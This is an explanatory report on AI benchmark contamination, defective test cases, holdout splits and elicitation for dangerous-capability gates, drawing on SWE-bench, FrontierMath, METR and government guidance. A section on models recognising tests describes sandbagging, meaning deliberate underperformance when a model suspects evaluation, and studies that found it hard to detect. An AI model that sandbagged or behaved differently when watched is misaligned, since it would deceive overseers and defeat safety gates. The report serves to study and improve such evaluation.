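A leaked case measures memory in the models that saw it. A defective case has a wrong answer key, a misleading description or bad tests, so it gives unreliable results even for models that have never seen it. SWE-bench, whose coding tasks come from real bug reports and their fixes, turned out to contain both leaked and defective cases.

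OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix problems in the original benchmark. Engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported on 138 of these that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test imported a function by a name the task description never mentioned, so a valid solution with any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description left out. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed.

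The evidence of leaks came from a separate experiment. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns, to see whether they could recall details that GPT-5 had not given them. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or their fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced the task's description and the fix, including the line numbers. This proves that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points the exposure added to their scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate.

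A leak can help a model more when the test cases are defective. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for, so a model that had never seen the parameter would have had to guess it. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

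Tasks like these can therefore help reveal contamination. If the 82 flawed tasks were truly impossible, no model could score above 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 51 of them. Some may have been hard rather than impossible, and a good engineer can sometimes guess a conventional name, but memorization is an obvious possible explanation.

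OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed". Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, had divided 1,865 tasks into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source repositories | Tasks and results published |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source repositories | Private, for later checks of overfitting |
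| Commercial | 276 | 18 private repositories from start-ups | Tasks private, results published |

SWE-bench Pro takes its public and held-out sets from repositories whose licences were expected to discourage companies from training on the code. Licences offer weaker protection than secrecy, and OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, although it was rarer and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory.

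GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. These gaps are far larger than any in MCP-Atlas, but they are poor evidence of contamination because the commercial tasks use a different kind of code. Deng and colleagues attribute the gaps to the difficulty of company codebases. They built the held-out set to mirror the public one, so it would allow a much better comparison. Evaluators would still need an older model as a reference, because the held-out tasks come from other repositories.

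In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the company had audited those tasks too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are defective. The true share could be higher, because the engineers didn't review the 445 tasks the filter had passed.

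The defects distort scores in both directions. Some good solutions fail because the tests are too strict, or because the description omits a requirement or points to the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. The engineers considered insufficient testing the most common problem in 9.4% of all public tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The audit does not cover how many tasks had leaked.

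Agents could also obtain answers to SWE-bench Pro during the test. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model, explains that the model's developers altered the official test environment so that agents couldn't find the reference solution in the log of the repository's changes. If the private sets use the same environment, this kind of leak raises both public and private scores and produces no gap between them.

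| | Leaked case | Defective case |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the score | Too high for models that saw it | Too low or too high, even for models that never saw it |
| Effect on the gap | Raises the public score if only public cases leaked | None if both sets have the same defects |
| How to find it | Reference models, rewritten cases, memorisation filters | Expert review, failures that all models share |
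| Remedy | Replace it with a new case | Correct or remove it, then rescore every model |

Defects can also create a gap by themselves. Suppose 30% of the cases in both sets are broken and always fail. An agent that solves 80% of the sound cases then scores 56% on each set. If the owner corrects only the errors that users report in the public set, until 10% of its cases are broken, the agent's public score rises to 72% while its holdout score stays at 56%. The 16-point gap looks like severe contamination, although the agent has learned nothing about the test. Owners should therefore look for the same errors in the holdout set, where no outsider can report them.

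Wrong answer keys are common even in tests written by specialists. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of reasoning in physics, examined 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Scoring programs also have errors. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used program accepted only about 70% of MATH's reference solutions, and they helped its developers correct it. Running the official solutions through the scoring program is an easy way to catch such errors before a gate depends on that program.

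That check fails if the reference solutions rely on the same faulty code as the grader, as happened in the power-systems benchmark. All three agents located a fault in the same section of a network, and the grader marked them all wrong. Trashchenkov found that the grader's model of the fault sensors was off by one position. The reference solver used the same function, so its answers had matched the grader's. Trashchenkov now treats any case that all agents fail as possibly defective and inspects it. This method works best while agents solve most cases. On a harder test, all agents will also fail many sound cases, and someone has to work out the answers independently.

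## Splits in tests for dangerous capabilities

In a dangerous-capability gate, evaluators tune the test, whereas in a promotion gate developers tune the system to get a high score. The evaluators rewrite the prompts, add tools, allow more attempts and sometimes fine-tune a copy of the model, because an attacker could do the same. Tuning too little is worse than tuning too much, because the evaluators could miss a dangerous ability.

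The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, wrote in a July 2025 post, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, that elicitation can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. Developers don't always do enough elicitation. In an October 2024 entry in its log of safety policy changes, Anthropic (2026) said that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought this was unlikely to have hidden much ability. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed elicitation.

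Holding some cases back helps evaluators avoid false alarms. If they fit their prompts to the test cases, the score goes up, which may lead to unnecessary safeguards. Those safeguards have drawbacks, and a company that has had several false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Fresh cases also show how often the finished prompts and tools still cause the model to fail, which evaluators need to know before they trust a low score.

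### METR's guidelines, step by step

METR published its *Guidelines for capability elicitation* in March 2024, as a proposal that it had not fully tested. The procedure uses a development set and a separate test set of similar tasks:

1. Evaluators run the model on the development set and read the transcripts, which are the full records of its attempts.
2. They sort the failures. A spurious failure has a cause that a competent user could easily remove, such as a refusal or a badly formatted command. A real failure comes from a lack of ability. A trade-off failure is one that evaluators could fix only by making the model worse at other tasks.
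3. They improve the prompts, tools and training until few spurious failures remain.
4. They run the finished setup on the test set, where they may repair only certain permitted kinds of failure.
5. They look for warning signs that the elicitation was poor, such as a development score far above the test score.
6. They have the transcripts reviewed.

Suppose a company has 200 tasks that test whether a model can break into small computer networks, and assigns 100 to each set. As in the earlier example, the company will add safeguards unless the upper 95% bound on the model's success rate is below 20%, so it will add them if the model solves more than 13 of the 100 test tasks.

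The model solves eight of the 100 development tasks with a plain prompt. The evaluators read the transcripts of the 92 failures and classify 40 as spurious. In most of these 40, the model refused or wrote commands that the tool couldn't read. The evaluators fine-tune a copy of the model to stop it refusing, rewrite the tool's instructions and test again.

| Result | Development set, plain prompt | Development set, after tuning | Test set, before repairs |
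|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 8 | 27 | 11 |
| Spurious failure | 40 | 6 | 9 |
| Trade-off failure | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Real failure | 47 | 59 | 70 |

The number of real failures on the development set rises because a model that no longer refuses a task may still lack the skill to complete it.

On the first test result, 11 out of 100, the company would waive the safeguards. But nine of the failures are spurious, because the model refused six tasks and the simulated network crashed during three. The evaluators had listed both as problems they could fix, so they fix the causes and rerun those nine tasks. The model solves five, which raises its score to 16 out of 100 and the upper bound to about 23%, so the company adds safeguards.

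The evaluators also notice that a hint about where administrators store passwords would probably have helped with several of the real failures. They are not allowed to add this hint, because that would fit the prompt to the test tasks.

When a team acts on failures in a holdout, the set normally no longer counts as held out. The exception for permitted repairs is reasonable because these repairs remove obstacles that have little to do with the capability being tested. Rerunning only the failed tasks gives the model a second chance at them, which raises the score slightly, but for this gate it is safer to overestimate a dangerous capability than to underestimate it.

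Even after the repairs, the development score is 11 points above the test score. The standard error of the gap is about 6 points, so chance could explain it but probably doesn't. In a promotion gate, such a gap would mean that the development score overstated the system's ability. In a test for dangerous capabilities, it also suggests that the test score may understate the danger. If the prompts worked best on the tasks that the evaluators had studied, an attacker who tuned prompts for one target might succeed closer to 27% of the time than 16%.

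The trade-off failures are a similar problem. Telling the model to check every command twice may help it with delicate tasks but make it run out of time on long ones. Evaluators need one setup for the whole test, but an attacker can choose whichever suits the target. If using the right setup for each task solved all ten trade-off failures in the test set, the score would be 26%.

The weakest part of the procedure is sorting the failures by cause. If a model gives up after three attempts, one reader may attribute the failure to a lack of skill, and another to a lack of persistence that a better prompt would fix. In the example, three more successes would have reversed the first result, so the gate's decision can depend on how someone reads a few transcripts. The review should include people who didn't do the tuning and have no stake in a low score.

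### The UK institute and the international network

The AI Security Institute wrote its protocol as a checklist for its own teams. The institute asks researchers to establish a baseline, identify the type of analysis and run a pilot study. It also requires them to avoid data leakage and to deal properly with differences between tuning tasks and test tasks. The institute's post does not give sizes for the sets, and it covers effort in more detail than data separation. Researchers should find and fix egregious failures, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might improve performance. They also report attempts that didn't help, to save colleagues from repeating the work, and these reports provide a record of how hard the team tried.

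A July 2026 document is more specific. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is a best-practice guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union. It builds on a draft that the US standards agency put out for comment in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Where possible, evaluators should divide the cases into three sets that don't overlap:

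- an exploratory set of two to five cases, for trying things out by hand
- a tuning set with 70 to 80% of the cases, for adjusting prompts and settings
- an evaluation set with the other 20 to 30%, for the final result only

Evaluators shouldn't look at the evaluation set while they tune, and they should record how they assigned the cases. The guide calls tuning on the cases used for the final result "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". It refers readers to the UK institute's protocol for details of the three-way split.

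The percentages are a rule of thumb, and according to the guide, the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. For a gate, the size of the evaluation set matters even more. If the company in the example had put 50 of its 200 tasks in the evaluation set, the model could have solved at most five without triggering safeguards. A model with a true success rate of 10%, half the threshold, would then trigger them in about 38% of tests, compared with 12% when the set has 100 tasks. A company with few cases has to choose between tuning well and measuring precisely, while one with thousands can do both without using three quarters of them for tuning.

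| | METR | AI Security Institute | International network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets | Development and test | Separation required, no sizes given | Exploratory, tuning and evaluation |
| Changes after the final test begins | Permitted kinds of repair only | Not specified in the post | Rerun affected parts if needed, and record why |
| Main protection against a low score | Sorting failures and reading transcripts | Fixing egregious failures, exhausting prompting techniques | Tuning on most of the cases, reading transcripts |

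The network is less strict about the final run than its three-way split suggests. It tells evaluators to read the transcripts of failed runs, look for bugs and refusals, and consider rerunning the affected parts. It doesn't list which fixes they may make, so a team that wanted a particular result would have more freedom than under METR's rule.

A company that hosts someone else's model may run it in a degraded state, for example with lower numerical precision or a lower limit on input length. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends also using the exploratory set to catch this, by comparing results on it with the developer's published scores. Five cases are enough to detect a model that hardly works but too few to detect a 10-point drop, so a dangerous-capability gate should use the tuning set for this check.

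According to the guide, evaluators should always grade different models the same way, but they may prompt each model differently if the goal is to find out what it can do. This matters for relative assessments, in which a low score compared with an approved model can end the testing. The Frontier Model Forum asks for both consistent testing protocols and proper elicitation. If evaluators spent a month tuning prompts for the older model and reused them unchanged for the new one, the protocol would look consistent but could make the new model seem weaker than it is. Evaluators should instead put equal effort into tuning prompts for each model, even if the prompts end up different.

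The network's guide covers automated tests such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. It excludes tests of agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them, and refers readers to other documents, including a METR protocol for agents. Evaluators can't rely on the guide alone for gates on cyberattack abilities, because much of that testing uses agents.

### What the developers' frameworks leave open

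OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. These frameworks cover dangerous capabilities at length but include little about how to divide the test cases.

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to classify abilities as High or Critical, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) quotes the definitions for cybersecurity. A model reaches High if, among other things, it automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if it can develop working attacks on many well-protected real-world systems without human help, using previously unknown flaws. The definitions describe what a model can do in the world but don't specify a test, a pass rate or a set of held-out cases, so a company has to choose tests that stand in for them.

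Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July 2026, states that the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic instead publishes a risk report every three to six months with its evaluations, their results and its reasoning. The policy's main text doesn't require evaluators to separate the cases they tune on from those they report. The policy also relies less on a gate and more on the judgement of the company's leaders.

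The most serious thresholds are hard to turn into test cases. Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated AI research had probably doubled the pace of progress. No holdout set of coding tasks measures either condition directly. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in its policy log that confidently ruling out the AI research threshold then in force was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

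Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in April 2026, was the latest version listed on the company's website in July 2026. The framework requires "early warning evaluations" run with suitable supporting software and computing power, because a model's users may build more capable systems around it. It also calls for conservative evaluations, because other people may put far more effort into bringing out a capability than the company put into testing for it. Its process for assessing risk has no rule about held-out cases.

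Such a rule would be useful because Google tests models repeatedly. It assesses several checkpoints (saved versions of a model) after training runs and may use lighter versions of the early warning evaluations to confirm that each stays below the threshold. If developers choose among checkpoints partly on those results, a final test on different cases would correct the selection bias.

A framework could reasonably leave out such details, because good practice changes faster than company policy and the right split depends on the test. But the system card that accompanies each model should then provide them.

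### What OpenAI's system card reports

The OpenAI card describes several biology and cybersecurity tests and gives their sources. Most have an "indicative threshold", a score that counts as evidence of a dangerous ability but is not conclusive by itself. The biology thresholds in the table are based on human experts' performance.

| Test | Cases | Source of the cases | Indicative threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
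|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 | Written and reviewed by virologists | 31% | 55.5% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Written for OpenAI and never published | 80% | 84.1%, with refusals counted as successes |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | Experts' own protocols, not available online | 36.4% | 48.0% |
| Capture-the-flag hacking tasks | 63 | Public challenges | Shown only in a chart | 96.7% |

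OpenAI calls the tacit-knowledge and TroubleshootingBench material "uncontaminated", and the experts who wrote TroubleshootingBench had to alter several steps in any protocol that came from a publication. Models are therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers, unless the material has leaked. But an unpublished set isn't necessarily a holdout, because evaluators could still tune their prompts on all 60 or 156 questions. It is unclear from the descriptions of these tests whether evaluators used separate questions for tuning.

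In one of the biology tests, "held-out" cases are those whose answers are hidden from the model. The model receives 5,000 protein sequences with measurements of how well each one packages into a virus shell used in gene therapy, and has to predict the ranking of 1,000 others. Hiding the answers from the model doesn't protect the result from tuning by evaluators, who could compare the scores of many prompts on the same 1,000 sequences.

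OpenAI uses a simple method to guard against refusals making a score too low. On the tacit-knowledge test, it reports both the ordinary score and the score with every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer counted as correct. For an earlier model, GPT-5.4, these scores were 65% and 83.8%, on either side of the 80% threshold. The second score probably overstates what the model knew, because the model might have got some of those questions wrong, but it suits this kind of gate as an upper limit. However, the adjustment covers only visible refusals, not poor prompts or answers that the model got wrong on purpose.

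ProtocolQA is the only test in the table on which every GPT-5.6 model scored below the threshold. If its questions are independent, the upper 95% bound on the best score is about 51%, three points below the threshold. A three-point gain from better prompts would close that gap. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry regardless of this result.

For the hacking tasks, OpenAI chose 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, rarely solved. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this makes the set unusually hard for the model used to choose it, so the improvement since then looks larger than it is. Solutions to public challenges may also be in the training data, which would exaggerate the progress further. Even without these effects, a model with a near-perfect score would probably be well above the threshold.

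OpenAI needed other evidence to rule out the Critical level. It had GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three, search for flaws in widely used, well-protected software over several days. No training text can contain the solution to a flaw that nobody has found, so memorisation is much less of a problem. The model found promising flaws and in some cases gained some control over the software, but never produced a complete working attack. Like any result of zero successes, this rules out more if more programs were tested and if the evaluators set up the search well.

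### Errors that a split does not reveal

Memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is, and weak elicitation makes it look safer. Splitting the test cases does not fully correct either error. If evaluators randomly divide a published benchmark into tuning and evaluation sets, a model that trained on the benchmark has seen both. Its scores on the two sets are inflated by about the same amount, so comparing them does not reveal the problem. Likewise, a missing tool or a low limit on answer length reduces both scores.

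The errors can also offset each other, which hides both. Suppose a model could solve 30% of fresh tasks with good prompts and tools. The evaluators' poor setup lowers its score by 12 points, but memorized solutions raise it by 10, so it scores 28%, close to the correct figure. The company later replaces the benchmark with new tasks and keeps the same setup. The score falls to 18%, and if the threshold is 20%, a model that should trigger safeguards no longer does. Removing the contamination has made the gate less safe, because the contamination had been compensating for weak elicitation.

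Evaluators therefore have to check for the two errors separately. They can detect memorisation by testing the model on new or rewritten cases, and they can find out whether the score was too low by doing more elicitation on the development set. If the development score is still rising when they run out of time, a low test score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Models that recognise the test

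Sealing a set hides the cases from people and from training data, but the model still has to read each case to attempt it. If it recognises that it is being tested, it can do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A neat puzzle in an isolated computer may be enough of a clue, even if the model has never seen the case before. The model could sandbag on both the development and test sets, so the two scores would agree.

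Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. A model that recognises a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and neither ability proves that it will underperform.

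*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the AI Security Institute and partners, tested whether evaluators could catch a model that hides its ability. One team trained five models, some of which hid their ability under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models using their answers, their internal activity and further training, but couldn't reliably tell them apart from the honest ones. The result shows that this deception is hard to detect, but because the researchers built it in, the study doesn't measure how often it occurs.

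Training was the most useful method. Training on a single correct demonstration brought out the full performance of the models that were hiding their ability. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity matters less for a dangerous-capability gate, because if one demonstration brings out a dangerous skill, an attacker who can fine-tune the model can bring it out too. A split makes this method more trustworthy, because evaluators can train the model on development cases and test it on others. If they trained it on the test cases, it might just learn the answers.

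The 2026 documents treat the problem as unsolved. The network's guide warns that models may change their behaviour when something in the input suggests a test, and may recognise a test without mentioning it. It asks evaluators to report any recognition that the model does mention and to discuss how it may have affected the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists for that assessment include the possibility that those capabilities are stronger than the company believes, and that models recognise tests more often than it thinks.

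## Who holds the sealed set and what a gate report must say

Sealing a test protects its score, but it also stops outsiders from checking the cases. A customer who reads that an agent passed a test of 180 secret cases can't tell whether the answer key is right, whether the cases resemble real work, or whether the agent's developer had seen them. The customer has to trust the organisation that keeps the cases (the holder), and usually has only a written report to rely on.

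### Private cases and a public design

Truong and colleagues argue that a test can keep its cases secret and still be open to scrutiny. They separate a test's content (its questions, answer key and scoring rules) from its design (a definition of the ability it should measure and evidence that its scores reflect that ability). Their ideal test has private content, so that nobody can train on it, and a public design, so that outsiders can judge what a score means. They compare five existing tests with this ideal.

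| Test | Content | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT (US college entrance exam) | Confidential | Specifications and validity studies published | Written for people, who remember few questions |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Secret, often even after the test | Protocols and detailed results published | Few details of the specific tasks |
| SEAL (Scale AI) | Unpublished | Broad categories published | Scale AI also sells training data |
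| Chatbot Arena | New prompts from visitors, public ranking formula | Mostly open | Companies can tune for the formula |
| HELM (Stanford) | Almost all published | Fully documented | Models can train on the cases |

The SAT comes closest to the ideal. Its owner, the College Board, publishes studies of how well scores predict university grades, so people can judge the exam without seeing the current questions. Scale AI protects its SEAL cases about as well, but it also sells training data, which creates a conflict of interest. That data may resemble the tests it writes, which would help its clients even if no case leaked.

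Truong and colleagues also draw on economic models of incentives. In one, a worker who doesn't know which of two sets of weights will apply to the tasks has to spread effort across all of them. Similarly, a developer who doesn't know the test cases has more reason to improve a model's general ability. But developers who pool their scores may be able to work out what a fixed hidden set contains, which puts those working alone at a disadvantage.

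All this makes the proposal plausible, but the five comparisons don't test it. They describe how each test works without measuring whether keeping the content private and the design public makes scores more accurate.

Truong and colleagues would keep scoring thresholds secret along with the questions. That part of the proposal needs to change for a gate, because outsiders need to know that the company didn't choose its pass mark after seeing the score. A company that wants to hide the threshold from its engineers can publish a hash of it before the test and reveal the number afterwards.

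### FrontierMath's sponsor and its errors

Supporters of fully open tests object that private cases can hide errors and favour people with special access. They would publish every case and keep adding new ones to deal with contamination. FrontierMath, several hundred very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, provides evidence on both objections.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned holdout of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the problem statements. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before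 OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known who was paying. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the episode as an example of what happens when evaluators don't disclose their funding and ties.

The holdout was meant to show whether OpenAI's access affected its scores. In The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, says he believes OpenAI reported its o3 score accurately, but that Epoch AI can't vouch for it until it tests the model on the holdout. A verbal agreement also covered how OpenAI would use the data. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out that breaking a written commitment would carry more legal risk.

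Giving a company the statements without the solutions is weak protection, because the company could pay mathematicians to solve the problems. Epoch AI was stricter with Tier 4, a later set of 50 even harder problems. Of the 48 that it didn't publish, it withheld 20 from OpenAI entirely. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* compare results on those 20 with results on the other 28.

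| Model | Problems | Solved, OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, Epoch AI holds them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should have done better on the problems it could see. GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on those problems in Tiers 1–3, but the gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from −5 to 25 points. In Tier 4, both models did better on the held-out problems. Those problems may be easier, and testing a reference model from another company would help to show whether they are. These results give no good reason to think that OpenAI misused its access, but the holdouts are too small to rule out a substantial advantage.

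The objection about hidden errors has much stronger support. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the new version, released on 12 June, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose and the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

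Errors on this scale matter more for a gate with a fixed threshold than for a ranking. If a third of the answer keys are wrong, a model that solves every problem scores about 67%. A dangerous-capability gate with a threshold of 70% would then never trigger safeguards.

Errors can go unnoticed even when the cases are public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a mistake in a public problem that wasn't fixed until January 2026, nearly a year after the date in that set's name. Several models had correctly answered the misstated problem. SWE-bench Pro's public tasks also had many defects. But outsiders can at least look for errors in public cases, while the holder of a private set has to pay for a review or invite someone to do it.

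A test built from unsolved problems can avoid some of this conflict. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) consists of 68 open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, chosen from 652. Nobody could leak a solution at the start because none was known, and the test needs no secret answer key because models must submit formal proofs that a computer can check. For later models, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* proposes to remove problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This works for unsolved mathematics, but a gate for a coding agent needs ordinary bugs, which have known fixes.

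### Choosing a holder

A developer, an independent evaluator or a public body can hold a sealed set. Each has different advantages.

| Holder | Incentive | Expertise | Leak risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Wants its model to pass | Knows the model best | Cases stay inside the company, close to the people who build the model |
| Independent evaluator | Needs a reputation for accuracy, but may depend on developers for money and access | Often specialised in testing | Usually has to send cases to the developer's servers |
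| Public body | Has no product to sell, but depends on public funding | May struggle to hire specialists | Low if it runs models on its own machines |

A developer's knowledge of its model is most useful for elicitation in dangerous-capability tests, but the developer's reports are harder to trust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites research showing that third parties often measure substantially lower scores than developers report. It also describes how Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena that differed considerably from the version it released. A gate report therefore has to identify the exact version tested, and the company has to release that version.

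Independent evaluators can accept a developer's money on terms that limit the developer's influence. When xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4, Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish the result whatever it was. Such terms stop a customer from suppressing a bad score, although the evaluator may still hope for more work from that customer. The evaluator can also run the test without the developer watching. In the test reported in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a report on an AI research assistant, Epoch AI staff typed in the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers themselves. The assistant solved 23 of the 48 problems, and its developers saw neither the problems nor its work on them.

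Public bodies have long run tests of this kind, including the face recognition tests. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a voluntary programme that tests AI models on hidden data in an isolated environment. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists only three initial tasks, all in image analysis, for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme cannot yet serve as the basis for a gate on coding agents or cyberattack abilities.

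Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, identify independence and resources as the main institutional problems in evaluating AI. Their opening example shows that buyers can lose even the right to test. A law school nearly bought a licence for an AI system under terms that prohibited any "test or review", but got the restrictions removed in last-minute negotiations. US federal agencies, by contrast, must make sure their contracts let them test AI used in high-stakes settings.

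If a gate's errors could cause serious harm, dividing the work is safer than relying on one holder. The developer can tune prompts and tools on the development set, an independent evaluator can keep the holdout set and run the test, and a public body can inspect the cases and the access log. The evaluator's fee should be fixed before the test and paid whatever the result. Dividing the work costs more and takes longer than an internal test, so it makes little sense for nightly tests of small changes.

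### Fixing the rule before the test

Even an honest holder can get a misleading result by choosing the analysis after seeing the data. Preregistration prevents this. Before the test, the company writes down the threshold, the analysis and the decision that will follow from each result, then publishes the document or a hash of it.

The way evaluators treat failed runs can change a gate decision. In Epoch AI's tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved nine of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, or 19%. Another three problems counted as wrong because the connection kept failing, even after at least ten retries. The score would have been 20% with those three left out, and 25% if the model had solved them all. If a gate's threshold had been 20%, an evaluator could have determined the decision by choosing how to treat the failed runs after seeing the results.

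A preregistered plan should also cover defective cases. If a case's script rejects correct answers, someone who doesn't know how each version did on that case should decide whether to correct or remove the case. The report should give the results before and after the correction. Epoch AI did much of this in January 2026, when it found problems with two Tier 4 cases. It regraded old answers to one and reran the other on every model that had scored above 10%.

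The company sometimes has to change its plans, for example because of a security flaw in the test software. It can do so as long as the report states what changed, when, and whether anyone had seen holdout results by then.

### What the report should contain

NIST's draft AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance with three main sections, which cover choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The international network's guide, NAAIMES (2026), builds on this draft but does not cover how to interpret results.

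STREAM is a more detailed checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. It has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives. The table shows where each item in a gate report fits in the NIST draft and which STREAM criterion comes closest.

| Item in a gate report | NIST section | Closest STREAM criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and analysis fixed beforehand | Objectives | Results that would change the conclusion, and whether evaluators preregistered them |
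| How evaluators split the cases, and the number per stratum | Objectives | Total number of cases |
| Every use of the holdout, and who saw the results | Running | None |
| Number of candidates tried | Running | None |
| Scores on all sets, with intervals | Reporting | Scores, uncertainty and number of runs |
| Excluded or failed runs | Running and reporting | None |
| Contamination checks | Reporting | None |
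| Changes since the last gate | Reporting | None |

STREAM has gaps here because it is a standard for reporting the risks of a finished model. It covers other things well, such as how graders worked, how experts performed and whether evaluators disagreed about the results. A dangerous-capability report should include these and describe the elicitation in detail, but a promotion gate's report can usually omit the comparison with experts.

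The simple formulas for the intervals are enough if cases are independent. NIST's companion document, AI 800-3, proposes generalised linear mixed models, which can account for differences between cases and between runs. It reports that these models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. Of its 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one of the reports and eight were fully met. Individual tests were reported much less completely. The best-reported test in the Gemini report met five of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23.

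No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described elicitation or stated concrete conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission is the most serious for a gate, because readers can't tell whether any result would have led to stronger safeguards. The lack of example questions matters most for private tests. The Claude report described 33 questions about biological weapons so briefly that readers couldn't tell whether answering them required reasoning or just recall. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one question with the sensitive details removed, which reveals little about the rest.

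Missing details can change a reader's conclusion. The o3 report gave both o3 and its predecessor o1 a score of 59% on a virology test in which models picked a single answer. When the test's creators later used their recommended format, in which a model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the first result would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

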